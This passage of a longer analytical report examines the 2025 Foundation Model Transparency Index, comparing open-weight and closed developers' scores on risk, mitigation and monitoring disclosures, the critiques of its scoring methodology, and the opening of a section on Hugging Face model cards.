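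The closed group also has a high scorer, so leaving out only the open group's high scorers would be unfair. The next table trims both groups equally and adds the median (the middle company's score), which extreme values do not affect.

| Measure | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all companies | 50.0 | 34.9 |
| Mean without the top scorer in each group | 38.8 | 29.6 |
| Mean without the top two in each group | 29.7 | 26.8 |
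| Median | 32 | 37 |

Open developers still have higher means than closed ones after trimming, but the gap shrinks with each trim, and closed developers have the higher median. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Of the 1,287 ways to pick five of the thirteen companies, 199 (15%) give an average of 50 or more. This is only a rough guide, because the thirteen companies are not a random sample, but it is a reason not to put much weight on the difference.

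The comparison also depends on which flagship model each developer chooses. If Mistral had chosen an open model again and still scored 18, the open average would have been 44.7 and the closed average 37.3, halving the gap.

Customers seem to matter more than weights. Wan and colleagues class a company as enterprise-focused if it offers developers direct access to its flagship but has no mobile app for consumers. Combining their classes with the scores gives these averages:

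| Type of business | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise-focused | 80.5 (IBM, AI21 Labs) | 55.5 (Writer, Amazon) |
| Consumer-focused or mixed | 29.7 (DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba) | 28.0 (the other six) |

Among companies that serve consumers, open and closed developers score almost the same. Among enterprise-focused companies, open developers score much higher, but each group has only two companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses that build on a model take on some of its risks, and so have reason to ask how the developer made it. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it rather than on industry-wide incentives. The two explanations are compatible, since incentives can differ across the industry. Amazon is enterprise-focused but scored 39 points, so having business customers does not guarantee a high score.

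Open-weight developers do reliably score higher on a few indicators. Only the five open-weight developers earned the point for describing their model's architecture in detail, and they average 3.2 of the 4 points for basic information about the model, against 0.5 for the closed developers. Anyone who downloads the weights can see most of this information, so a developer gives up little by writing it down. These indicators and the point for open weights account for nearly four points of the fifteen-point gap between the groups. Most of the rest comes from the upstream domain, where IBM has a perfect score.

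In 2023 the highest scores ranged only from 47 to 54, as Stanford HAI reported, and open-weight developers had a clearer lead over closed ones. Three of the top four companies (Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI) had open flagship models. The gap narrowed in 2024. More recent evidence suggests that open weights are still a poor guide to the rest of a model's documentation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

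The membership of the two groups may soon change again. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4 according to Fortune (2026), and *Life After Llama* describes it as a move away from open weights. If the next edition scored Meta on a closed model and every company's total stayed the same, the open average would rise from 50 to 54.8 even if no open developer disclosed anything more.

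## What the Index found about risk and safety disclosure

OpenAI scored 35 and DeepSeek 32 in the 2025 edition of the Index. But on the ten indicators that most directly cover a model's dangers, five in the Risks subdomain and five in Model Mitigations, OpenAI earned seven points and DeepSeek two. This difference is hard to see in the totals because these indicators make up only a tenth of the Index.

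### The ten indicators

| Subdomain | What the developer must disclose | Companies with the point (of 13) | Open-weight developers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | The risks it considered during development | 9 | AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta |
| Risks | Measured results for most of those risks, published at release | 4 | AI21 Labs, IBM |
| Risks | Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the risk tests | 1 | IBM |
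| Risks | Which independent bodies tested the model before release, and on what terms | 2 | IBM |
| Risks | How many parties of each type it contracted to evaluate risks | 5 | AI21 Labs, IBM |
| Model Mitigations | The mitigations it applied during post-training | 8 | AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, IBM |
| Model Mitigations | Which risk each mitigation addresses | 5 | AI21 Labs, IBM |
| Model Mitigations | Risk results from before and after mitigation | 3 | IBM |
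| Model Mitigations | Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat that comparison | 0 | none |
| Model Mitigations | How it protects the weights from theft or unauthorised release | 8 | AI21 Labs, IBM |

Wan and colleagues give nine of these counts. The remaining one, for independent testing before release, can be calculated by subtraction from the subdomain scores, which also show that the two companies that earned the point were IBM and Writer. Earning the point does not prove that an independent test took place, because a company can also earn it by stating that no outsider tested the model.

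Three developers, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, earned the point for before-and-after results. This count needs a similar caution, because a developer can also earn the point by reporting that it does not reduce risk through post-training.

### What the low scorers disclosed

The next table gives each company's points in the two subdomains and in Post-deployment Monitoring, which has seven indicators. Mistral is in the closed group because its flagship model is closed.

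| Company | Flagship's weights | Risks (of 5) | Model Mitigations (of 5) | Post-deployment Monitoring (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | open | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| AI21 Labs | open | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | open | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | open | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Alibaba | open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | closed | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI | closed | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Anthropic | closed | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | closed | 2 | 3 | 4 |
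| Writer | closed | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Google | closed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Midjourney | closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Open average* | | 40% | 32% | 40% |
| *Closed average* | | 27.5% | 40% | 45% |

DeepSeek earned its only Risks point for a list of risks that Stanford CRFM pieced together from several documents. One DeepSeek web page names hallucination as a limitation of the technology, and privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination as areas of possible misuse. Much of the other evidence is rules for users of DeepSeek's online service, which forbid harassment, pornography and insults to martyrs, among other things. The scorers were fairly generous to award the point, because these rules are weak evidence of which risks the engineers considered while building R1, and none of the quoted passages mentions chemical or biological weapons.

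The Index gave DeepSeek a point for mitigations because the R1 paper describes a second round of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good outputs. This round was meant to make R1 more helpful and less harmful, and DeepSeek checked both the model's reasoning and its final answers for harmful content. DeepSeek missed the next point because it did not specify which risks the training addressed. It also gave no results from before and after the training.

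Meta earned its only Risks point for naming weapons, child safety and cyberattacks as areas of concern. It did not answer the questions about outside testers. On mitigations, according to Stanford CRFM, it quoted a blog post about using "the right level of safety data at each stage", which the scorers considered too vague. Meta also described Llama Guard 4, a separate model that checks prompts and responses for 14 categories of hazard. The scorers did not accept this either, because Llama Guard operates after deployment and the indicator covers changes made to the model itself. Their decision seems right, since anyone who downloads Llama 4 can run it without Llama Guard. Meta did get credit for Llama Guard in the Downstream Mitigations subdomain, where it earned four of five points.

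Meta might have scored better on mitigations if it had answered with a passage it quoted later, in response to a question about the model's tone. That passage, from the Llama 4 model card's discussion of fine-tuning, describes combining human-written and synthetic data to reduce safety risks, and including adversarial prompts. It is about as specific as the sentence that earned DeepSeek its point.

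Mistral's one point in Model Mitigations must be for protecting its weights from theft, because Wan and colleagues name all the companies that earned the other points and Mistral is not among them. This is natural to disclose for a closed model like Medium 3, but customers learn nothing from it about how the model behaves.

Alibaba earned no points on the 17 indicators in the table. This may be partly because the Index team prepared its report from public documents, which rarely cover matters such as contracts with testers. The seven companies that prepared their own reports earned 49% of the available Risks points, while the other six earned 13%. However, Anthropic, one of those six, earned seven of the ten points for risks and mitigations after giving extensive feedback on the report the team prepared. A developer with enough published material can therefore do well without filling in the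 questionnaire.

### Capability results and risk results

Developers publish far more results about what their models can do than about the harm those models might cause. The Index includes similar questions about capabilities, risks and mitigations, so readers can compare how many companies earned each point.

| Disclosure | Capabilities | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of them | 7 | 9 | 8 |
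| Test results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Companies were slightly more willing to list the risks they had considered than the capabilities they had trained for, but they disclosed much less about risk results than about capability results. Every company except Midjourney published capability results, while five of the nine that listed risks (Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Writer) did not earn the point for risk results. DeepSeek named 18 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar skills for R1, but the scorers found no risk evaluation.

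The scoring rules account for some of this gap. Scorers accept a "potentially incomplete" evaluation of several capabilities but require results on most of the risks that the company listed. A developer that lists five risks and publishes figures for two gets no point, though equally partial results on capabilities would earn one. The ratio of 12 to 4 therefore probably overstates the difference in what companies publish. The stricter rule did not affect the scores of Meta or DeepSeek, because neither company's report included any risk figures.

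### Risk thresholds and monitoring after release

Seven of the thirteen companies, including IBM and Meta, disclosed risk thresholds. To earn this point, which belongs to the Release subdomain, a company must explain which harms it assesses, roughly how it scores them, and what result would lead it to block, delay or change a release. The six companies that did not earn it were Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney, xAI and one that Wan and colleagues do not name.

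Meta's published framework sets out the thresholds that would stop a release, but the company disclosed no measurements of Llama 4 to compare with them. Readers have to rely on Meta's conclusion that the model did not cross those thresholds.

Post-deployment Monitoring covers what a company does when people find flaws in a model or misuse it. Three of its seven indicators concern outside researchers: whether the company rewards them for reporting flaws (a bug bounty), how they should report flaws, and whether the company promises not to sue those acting in good faith. Two more concern how the company handles reports of security breaches and of misuse. The last two cover cooperation with governments on testing and the collection of user feedback.

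IBM earned all seven points and AI21 earned five. Meta earned two, for its bug bounty and the accompanying reporting rules. DeepSeek and Alibaba earned none. Releasing open weights does not excuse a zero, because none of the seven indicators requires a developer to monitor how people use downloaded weights, which it cannot do. A company can publish an address for reports and a policy on researchers whether its model is open or closed. DeepSeek and Alibaba can also observe how people use their models through their own apps and online services.

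### Open and closed developers on safety

Open-weight developers had a higher average total score than closed ones, but they did not lead on every safety topic. They earned 10 of 25 possible points (40%) on Risks, compared with 11 of 40 (27.5%) for closed developers. Closed developers did better on Model Mitigations, with 16 of 40 (40%) compared with 8 of 25 (32%) for open developers, and slightly better on monitoring.

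The two larger gaps are not robust, because each depends largely on one company or one indicator. IBM earned half of the open group's ten Risks points, and the other four open developers earned 5 of 20 (25%), slightly below the closed average. The gap on mitigations comes almost entirely from the indicator on theft. Six of the eight closed developers described how they protect their weights, compared with two of the five open ones. This protection matters much less for a model that anyone may download, although its developer must still keep the weights secure until release. Without that indicator, open developers have 6 of 20 points (30%) and closed developers have 10 of 32 (31%).

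The Index therefore gives no good reason to think that releasing weights makes a company more or less forthcoming about safety. Scores vary much more within the open and closed groups than between them. Among open developers, IBM earned nine of the ten points for risks and mitigations and Alibaba earned none, while closed developers' scores ranged from zero to seven.

### Why companies disclose less about risk

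Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons why companies disclose more about capabilities than about risks. Good capability results help sell a model, and risk results could expose the company to lawsuits from people or businesses that the model harms.

Companies may publish capability results mainly as marketing, which would give them good reason to report high scores but little reason to help anyone check them. The data fits this explanation well. Twelve companies published results, but only AI21 and IBM released the means to reproduce them, and none reported how much of the test material was also in the training data.

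Legal risk could explain why nine companies listed risks but only four published test results. A general warning may help a company defend itself in court, while a measured failure rate could help the other side. This explanation is harder to assess because the Index does not measure each company's legal exposure. Testing for risks is also expensive, and a company that had never done it would leave the same gap in its documents as one hiding bad results.

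Customers also seem to affect what companies disclose. The four enterprise-focused companies (IBM, AI21, Writer and Amazon) earned 60% of the points on Risks, compared with 20% for the other nine. Without IBM, the enterprise-focused average is still 47%. Publishing risk results may help sell models to businesses that will have to answer for the models' mistakes. IBM, for instance, advertises its Granite models on trust and safety. This explanation is likelier than fear of lawsuits being the main influence, because businesses can sue too, so that fear would give enterprise-focused companies little reason to disclose so much more.

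Resources are a weaker explanation. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers can afford to write more policies, and they point to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety. The five Forum members in the Index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned 52% of the points on Model Mitigations, against 27.5% for the other companies. But Meta, a Forum member, earned no points, and Alibaba, another very large company, also earned none, while AI21, a start-up, earned three. Meta and Alibaba could easily have paid for the missing documentation, so their low scores must reflect their priorities.

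### Safety results published later

The indicator for risk results covers only what a developer publishes when it releases the model. This rule is reasonable, especially for open weights, because people start building on a model as soon as they can download it. A developer that scores zero may still have published results later.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and later described it again in a paper in *Nature*. The Index's scorers took the training data size, computing time and cost from the paper's supplement. Any safety results in the supplement would have come too late to count as published at release. Timing may also have affected Google, which Stanford HAI criticises for a long delay in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers questioned the company about the delay because it had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

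Meta has since published a much fuller account of safety testing for a different model. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. It reports that tests found elevated risks before mitigation, and that Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for use in its Meta AI assistant. This is close to meeting the Index's criteria on mitigations, and it suggests that fear of liability does not always keep Meta from disclosing unwelcome findings. Llama 4's risk results are still missing from Meta's report to the Index, although people can still download the model.

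### What a point does not establish

A developer earns the point for risk results by publishing numbers for most of the risks on its own list. The scorers do not judge whether the tests were difficult enough, whether the list left out something important, or whether the results were good. A developer that reported a 90% success rate for harmful requests would earn the same point as one that reported 2%. IBM has full marks on Risks, but its published results were for an earlier version of Granite than the one assessed.

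A company can also earn points on many of the indicators by disclosing that it did nothing. A developer could get all five points for Model Mitigations by stating that it neither mitigates risk nor protects its weights, though none of the thirteen companies scored that high. Disclosing inaction also earns the points for both Risks indicators on outside testers, for risk thresholds, and for four of the seven monitoring indicators. This makes some sense, because the Index measures disclosure and a buyer would want to know that a model had no safeguards.

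A company that took no safety measures and said so could therefore earn 12 of the 18 points discussed here. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba earned six points combined.

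## Objections to the Index's scoring, and the replies

In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert (2023) objected that the Index's team compared open models directly with closed ones, although outsiders cannot verify most of what closed developers claim. The post introduced a long critique that Nathan Lambert wrote with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, who also research open models. It appeared in October 2023, the same month as the Index's first edition, and a corrected version is on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit group that develops open models.

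The critics argued mainly from one case, BLOOM-Z, a multilingual model from the BigScience project that served as Hugging Face's flagship. The Index's team had ranked it second, behind Meta at 54 and ahead of OpenAI at 48. The critics rescored it at 85, far above any company's score in that edition. They disclosed that all four of them had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had.

The Index's team replied partly in correspondence, which the critics quote, and partly by revising the Index. The team had anticipated some of the objections in its 2023 paper. Lambert was later one of three outside researchers who reviewed the indicators for the 2025 edition.

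### Questions written for a hosted service

The critics distinguish a model from a hosted service. Researchers build a model once, describe it in a paper and release it under a licence. A hosted service is a product that a company maintains, often with several models behind it, under terms of service that it can enforce against customers. Many of the 2023 indicators made sense only for a service, such as whether users could appeal a penalty from the company and whether the product told users they were talking to an AI system.

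The critics counted more than ten questions that could not apply to any model released for research under a permissive licence. BLOOM-Z also missed seven of ten points on the handling of user data, which the project did not collect. It missed others for not reporting how many people the model affected or which industries used it. Hugging Face could not have known this without monitoring people who had downloaded the model, and the critics considered such monitoring a serious breach of trust.

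Stanford CRFM acknowledged in its 2023 paper that open developers may be unable to monitor the use of their models, but said they could still be fully transparent by explaining what they did and did not monitor. The team generally gave the point to developers that said they did not do something, and confirmed in correspondence that this rule covered user data. The critics replied that researchers cannot be expected to foresee and disclaim everything that someone might ask about.

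The next edition, in 2024, was a fairly good test of this disagreement. Hugging Face took part again, this time with the software company ServiceNow and BigCode, a research collaboration that both companies supported. Their model, StarCoder, was also open-weight, and the 100 questions were the same, but the developers now answered the questions themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) gave them 85 points, the year's highest score. They earned full marks on risks, where BLOOM-Z had earned none, and on usage policy, where BLOOM-Z had earned a fifth. Across the edition, the median open developer earned as many downstream points as the median closed one.

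An open project could therefore score well if someone answered the Index's questions. The critics were still right about the 2023 scores, because BLOOM-Z lost points for not stating what any informed reader would have known. This also happened in 2024, on a smaller scale. Bommasani and colleagues note that open developers often missed points on mitigations because they did not explicitly state that they had applied none.

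The critics also alleged plain errors. The Index's team had marked BLOOM-Z as not naming the owner of the computers used for training, although the critics said the model's paper did name it. The critics' rescoring also contained mistakes. In the first version, they complained that BLOOM-Z had lost points for not disclosing the wages and locations of the people who prepared its data, but the Index's table gives it both points. The corrected version drops that complaint and lowers the rescored total from 87 to 85. People connected with the model produced that figure, so it is better evidence that the official score was too low than of what the score should have been.

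For the 2025 edition, the team dropped the questions on appeals, on justifying penalties to users and on government inquiries, all of which the critics disliked. It merged the questions on "trustworthiness", for which the critics said no accepted tests existed, into the Risks subdomain. The new rule for developers that rent their computers and lack energy figures also addresses one of the critics' complaints. The team kept a question on detecting machine-generated content, though the critics had called it pointless for text because no reliable method existed. Wan and colleagues attribute the revisions to experience with earlier editions, conversations with companies and changes in the industry, so it is hard to tell how much the critique contributed.

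About a dozen of the 2025 indicators, such as those on free credits for researchers and on how often the company enforces its usage policy, are still designed for developers that run a service. This matters less than it did in 2023, because every developer in the 2025 edition is a company with products or customers. IBM, for instance, earned 33 of the 36 downstream points with an open-weight model.

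### Equal weight for every indicator

A list of 100 equally weighted questions implies a judgement about what matters, even if nobody intended one. The critics found that some elements of machine-learning research came up once in the 2023 list and others six or seven times. Access to a model's weights and training data, which they considered most fundamental, accounted for only three of the 100 points. They estimated that a project focused on releasing its model, data and evaluation procedures could score as low as 30.

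In correspondence, the team replied that a developer that released its model weights could earn six points, including points for a change log and a policy on retiring old versions. The critics found that GPT-4, a closed model, had earned five of the six, so their complaint about how much the Index counts open release stands.

The 2023 paper argues that yes-or-no scoring makes decisions simpler and less subjective and reduces the overlap between questions, though it concedes that the method loses some valuable information. This argument addresses how the team scored each indicator but not why the indicators have equal weights. The practical case for equal weights is that any alternative would require somebody to decide how much a risk evaluation should count relative to an energy figure, and companies would dispute the answer.

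Readers can test how much the weights matter, because Wan and colleagues publish percentages for the fifteen largest subdomains. The table compares each company's total with two alternatives. One counts all fifteen subdomains equally, however many indicators they contain, and the other counts only Risks and Model Mitigations.

| Company | Total (of 100) | Subdomains weighted equally (%) | Risks and Model Mitigations only (of 10) |
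|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 93 | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | 69 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 64 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 52 | 7 |
| Google | 41 | 40 | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | 42 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 38 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 33 | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | 37 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | 20 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 16 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 17 | 0 |

Weighting the subdomains equally changes little. Meta passes DeepSeek and Amazon passes Google, but no company moves more than one place. The average lead of open developers over closed ones stays at about 15 points.

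Counting only the two safety subdomains changes the ranking much more. OpenAI rises from seventh to joint second, and Writer falls from second to sixth. On every measure, IBM is first and Alibaba, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI are near the bottom. The order of the companies in between depends on what the reader cares about, so a buyer interested in safety should use the subdomain scores instead of the total.

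The critics would probably have rejected the safety column altogether. In their view, writing about the harm a model might do is not transparency, just as a gun company does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. That is a fair criticism of awarding points for listing risks in general terms. It is much less convincing for test results, because a developer that measured how often its model produced harmful output has information the public lacks.

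Seven of the 2025 indicators come close to open-source researchers' own conception of transparency: open weights, released code, outside access to the training data, a description of the data good enough to rebuild it, and reproducible tests of capabilities, risks and mitigations. IBM earned six of these points and AI21 two. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned one, for the weights, and no closed developer earned more than one. Giving these indicators more weight, as open-source researchers might prefer, would therefore help IBM, but the best-known open-weight developers would still score poorly.

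A related complaint is that some indicators are successive levels of one question. Among the risk indicators, for example, a company with no list of risks can hardly earn the point for results, and without results it has nothing for outsiders to reproduce, so it can lose three points for one omission. However, separate indicators also give partial credit to a company that does part of the work, which a single yes-or-no question would not.

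### Credit for effort in reporting

The critics called the Index "a mostly pay-to-win game". They expected large companies to hire people to write documents addressing every item on the checklist, and small companies and independent researchers to fall behind.

The critics were right that effort raises scores but wrong about which companies would benefit. Wan and colleagues class six of the thirteen companies as established technology firms and seven as start-ups. The established firms' final scores average 41.0 and the start-ups' 40.4, and two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, came second and third. A long answer does not guarantee a point. Amazon stated for 33 indicators that it did not publicly disclose the information, and Google did so for 30. Amazon made this statement about its system for numbering model versions and did not get the point.

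The effect of effort is clearest in the gap between reports prepared by companies, which averaged 54 points, and those prepared by the team, which averaged 25. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may have included information the team could not have found, or that the companies that declined to prepare reports may be more secretive.

They support the first explanation with indicators on which only company-prepared reports earned a point. These make up 59% of the upstream indicators, 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones, or 33 in all. An organisation chart, for example, is seldom public. But six of the 33 come from IBM alone, which prepared its own report, and a group of generally open companies would produce the same pattern.

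For the second, they compare the groups on six indicators for which the evidence must be public anyway, such as released code or terms of use. Companies with their own reports earned an average of 4.6 of these points and the others 3.5, a gap of 18 percentage points. This understates the difference, because every company earned the same two points. On the remaining four indicators, the averages are 2.6 and 1.5, a gap of about 28 percentage points, nearly as large as the 29-point gap in the totals. Four indicators are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that much of the gap would remain if everyone relied on public documents.

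Earlier editions provide more direct evidence that reporting itself raises scores. Three companies had the same flagship model and were scored on the same indicators in 2023, when the team gathered the information, and in 2024, when the companies did.

| Company and model | 2023, team-prepared | 2024, company-prepared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 | +50 |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 54 | 60 | +6 |
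| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 48 | 49 | +1 |

AI21's score rose mostly because the company disclosed new information. During the process, it released its first model card for Jurassic-2 and an estimate of the carbon emissions from training. OpenAI evidently had little it was willing to add. Both explanations are therefore correct, but their relative importance varies too much between companies for a standard deduction from company-prepared scores to work.

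Bommasani and colleagues said that asking companies to report would help researchers miss less, make answers clearer, and make the work cheaper. They also saw new disclosures as a benefit, since the reports are public. In a footnote, they asked whether information counts as public if a careful search fails to find it.

When comparing open-weight developers, it makes sense to treat a score prepared by the Index team as a minimum. DeepSeek's 32 is a better result than Meta's nearly equal 31 because only Meta answered the questions itself.

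### Comparing one year with another

Stanford CRFM's results page for 2025 lists first the finding that companies scored worse, with the average falling 17 points. The page then explains that the indicators changed, but a reader who stops at the headline will take the fall as a measurement of the industry. Any two editions of the Index differ in more than one way.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
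|---|---|---|
| Indicators left unchanged | 100 | 9 |
| Companies scored in both editions | 8 | 9 |
| Of these, companies with the same flagship | 3 | 0 |
| Who prepared the reports on these companies | The team, then the companies | The companies, then the team for two of the nine |

Bommasani and colleagues defended revising an index by citing the Human Development Index, the United Nations measure of living standards. Its publishers changed it several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely because academics criticised it, and it is still widely trusted. The precedent justifies improving the questions, but not comparing editions by subtracting one average score from another. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the changes to the Human Development Index complicated such comparisons too.

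The rise in scores from 2023 to 2024 needs to be read as cautiously as the later fall. The average rose 21 points, but information that companies released during the process added an average of 14.2 points. Without it, the 2024 average would have been about 44, only 7 points above 2023's. The group of companies had also changed.

Wan and colleagues attempt a stricter comparison of the same companies on the nine indicators that did not change. They publish only examples, with no total, but some of the examples are clear. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. For GPT-4, it had also described how it enforced its usage policy, with automated classifiers, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans. The corresponding document for o3 contains much less on enforcement, and the passage that Wan and colleagues quote concerns only refusals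 to generate certain images.

These losses do not depend on scoring, so they are better evidence of declining disclosure than the averages. But they do not establish a trend, because Wan and colleagues selected them to illustrate regression and give no matching list of gains. IBM and Writer improved a great deal in the same period.

Willingness to take part is easier to compare, since it does not depend on the indicators. The share of approached companies that agreed to prepare a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The team approached a different set of companies each year, but at least fourteen were on both lists. Of those fourteen, eleven prepared reports in 2024 and seven in 2025. One company that declined in 2025 told the team that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said that its staff were too busy. A third considered this kind of transparency inappropriate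 for a business selling to enterprises, although the three highest scorers all sell to enterprises.

### One model per company, and no non-profits

The critics thought BLOOM-Z was a strange choice of flagship. BigScience's main model was BLOOM, which the project had built to demonstrate transparent development. BLOOM-Z was a later version with further training, and some of BLOOM's documentation did not cover the additions. The critics also objected to treating BLOOM-Z as Hugging Face's model, since only four of its paper's nineteen authors worked there.

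The 2023 paper explains that developers document their models unevenly, so the team had to pick one model from each. OpenAI released the weights and many details of Whisper, its speech-recognition model, but disclosed very little about GPT-4. A flagship is a reasonable guide to how a company treats its most important product, but it can be a poor guide to the company's open models, as Mistral's change of flagship illustrates. Averaging over several models would require far more work. Since 2024, participating companies have chosen their own flagships within the team's guidelines, which avoids a repeat of the dispute over BLOOM-Z.

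Excluding non-profit and academic developers has larger consequences. In 2023 the team justified it on the grounds that companies last, which lets researchers track their improvement, and that proposed regulation was aimed at companies. Both reasons are sound for an index meant to put pressure on companies. By excluding these developers, the team also partly concedes the critics' first objection, because the 2025 edition leaves out the projects for which questions about customers and products made least sense.

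The drawback is that the Index no longer covers the kind of developer with the best record on training data. In 2023 BLOOM-Z was the only model to earn more than half of the upstream points. In 2024 StarCoder earned all 32. Its developers were also the only ones to earn points for describing who created the data, its copyright and licence status, and the personal information in it. StarCoder qualified because Hugging Face and ServiceNow are companies, but BigCode, which developed it, was an open scientific collaboration.

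No comparable project appears in the 2025 edition, so its comparison of open and closed developers applies only to companies. Readers should not take the 50-point average for open developers as an estimate for open models in general. The average could be too low, given the record of research collaborations, but not every small open developer discloses a lot. The lowest scorer in 2024 was Adept, a start-up with an open-weight flagship, at 33 points. (Wan and colleagues state that the bottom-scoring developer was closed in all three editions, which is a mistake.)

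### Points for missing information, and statements that nobody checks

The team answered the critics by giving companies credit for disclosing inaction or ignorance. Under this rule, however, scores may rise simply because more companies have stated that a question does not apply to them.

The average score on data labour, the work of people who write or label training data, rose from 17% in 2023 to 50% in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues found that much of the rise came from three developers that reported using no outside labour: Microsoft, Mistral and the StarCoder group. Without them, the average was 36%. Of the developers that disclosed using outside workers, only Stability AI revealed what it paid them.

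Usage data is a clearer case. In 2025 Writer earned all five points in that subdomain and IBM four. Yet according to Wan and colleagues, no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model, and IBM and Writer said they lacked this information because their customers run the models. Those answers are honest and of some use, since a regulator can learn from them whom to ask next. But a reader who sees 100% for usage data will naturally assume that Writer has published usage figures.

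Under the 2025 rules, if a contract forbids a company to disclose something, the scorers generally award the point as long as the company is clear about the contract. This is probably too generous, because companies write their own contracts and could agree to secrecy that suits them. Recording such answers as a third category, alongside yes and no, would preserve the information without counting it as disclosure.

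The scorers assess only whether a company's answer contains what the indicator requires, not whether it is true. They also may not use press coverage, a rule Wan and colleagues defend by arguing that outside sources could be biased or wrong. The rule keeps rumours out of the scores, but it means that a company would not lose a point if a well-documented newspaper investigation contradicted it.

Bommasani and colleagues reason that companies know their models best and want to do well, so the information the companies compile should be complete. That may be true, but wanting to do well also gives companies a reason to exaggerate, and the team has no power to inspect training data or internal test records. The team does publish each answer with the company's approval, which at least creates a record that a journalist or a court could later compare with other evidence.

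Lambert's complaint about verification applies most strongly to closed models. Anyone who downloads Llama 4 can check what Meta has written about its architecture, whereas readers have to take a closed developer's description on trust. The scorers treat both as equally good disclosures. But no one can confirm from open weights what IBM spent on training or whether DeepSeek licensed its data, so open and closed developers are equally hard to check on those subjects.

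### Language, location and declared interests

The Index's whole team is based in the United States, so the problems of search language and Western framing may affect other foreign companies as well as Chinese ones. Wan and colleagues think this may have affected the scores, because the gap between American and other companies comes mainly from downstream topics such as usage, impact and accountability.

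The gap between American companies and the others is small. The nine American companies average 43.0 and the four others 35.5, but without IBM the American average falls to 36.5. The two lowest scorers are American.

The team's comparison of its own searches with those of its AI agent provides a rough check on the language problem. The agent found additional material on 16 indicators for Alibaba, 11 for DeepSeek and 17 for the French company Mistral, an average of 14.7. It found additional material on an average of 11.3 indicators for the three American companies whose reports the team prepared (Anthropic, Midjourney and xAI). The team therefore missed slightly more on average for the foreign companies, but less for DeepSeek than for Anthropic or xAI. The agent may have had the same difficulty with Chinese sources, so the comparison cannot rule out that both missed something.

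A better remedy would be for Chinese companies to prepare their own reports. The team approached at least five (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu, 01.AI and Zhipu AI) with help from people who had contacts there, but none agreed. Until they do, the scores of Alibaba and DeepSeek will be less certain than those of IBM or Meta.

The declared interests are both personal and institutional. Kevin Klyman, a lead author, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the team had finalized all scores by then, he did no further work on the project, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which hosts open models for customers, and consulted for Microsoft until 2023. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020, and Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024. The Stanford centre that publishes the Index and its parent institute have partnerships with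 several of the companies, including Google and IBM.

IBM's partnership deserves the most attention because IBM came first, 23 points ahead of Writer. Some decisions in its favour were generous, such as the point it received for explaining why it had not measured risk before mitigation, but a few lenient decisions could not account for a lead that large. Google, the other named partner, scored 41, almost exactly the average. The scores show no sign of systematic favouritism towards partners, and sceptics can check the published justifications for IBM's points.

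Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2024 that later editions might use scorers from outside the research team, but the 2025 edition did not. Using independent scorers would remove much of the doubt about conflicts of interest and better test whether other people can apply the criteria and reach the same results.

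## What model cards on Hugging Face say about limitations and risks

The 2025 Index covers thirteen companies, but Hugging Face hosted about 2.67 million public models in February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's sample, about two-thirds of the models belonged to accounts without a company, university or other institutional badge. Nobody can put questions to so many developers or read so many cards, so content analyses of the cards rely on programs to do most of the reading.

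The best-known results can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because they come from different samples of models and count different things. Chae and colleagues found safety-related fields on 75% of the models they examined. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) found in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* that about 85% of the cards with a risk section gave no substantive information about risk.

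### Model cards in 2022

Liang and colleagues collected every model card on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of the site's 74,970 model repositories (43%) had a card, but those repositories accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The team's program divided each card into sections and sorted these into seven types based on Hugging Face's template. It searched for keywords in both the headings and the text, because headings don't always describe the content. For example, a section headed "Model Trained Using AutoTrain" contains an estimate of carbon emissions, so it belongs under environmental impact. The table shows how often five of the seven types appeared.

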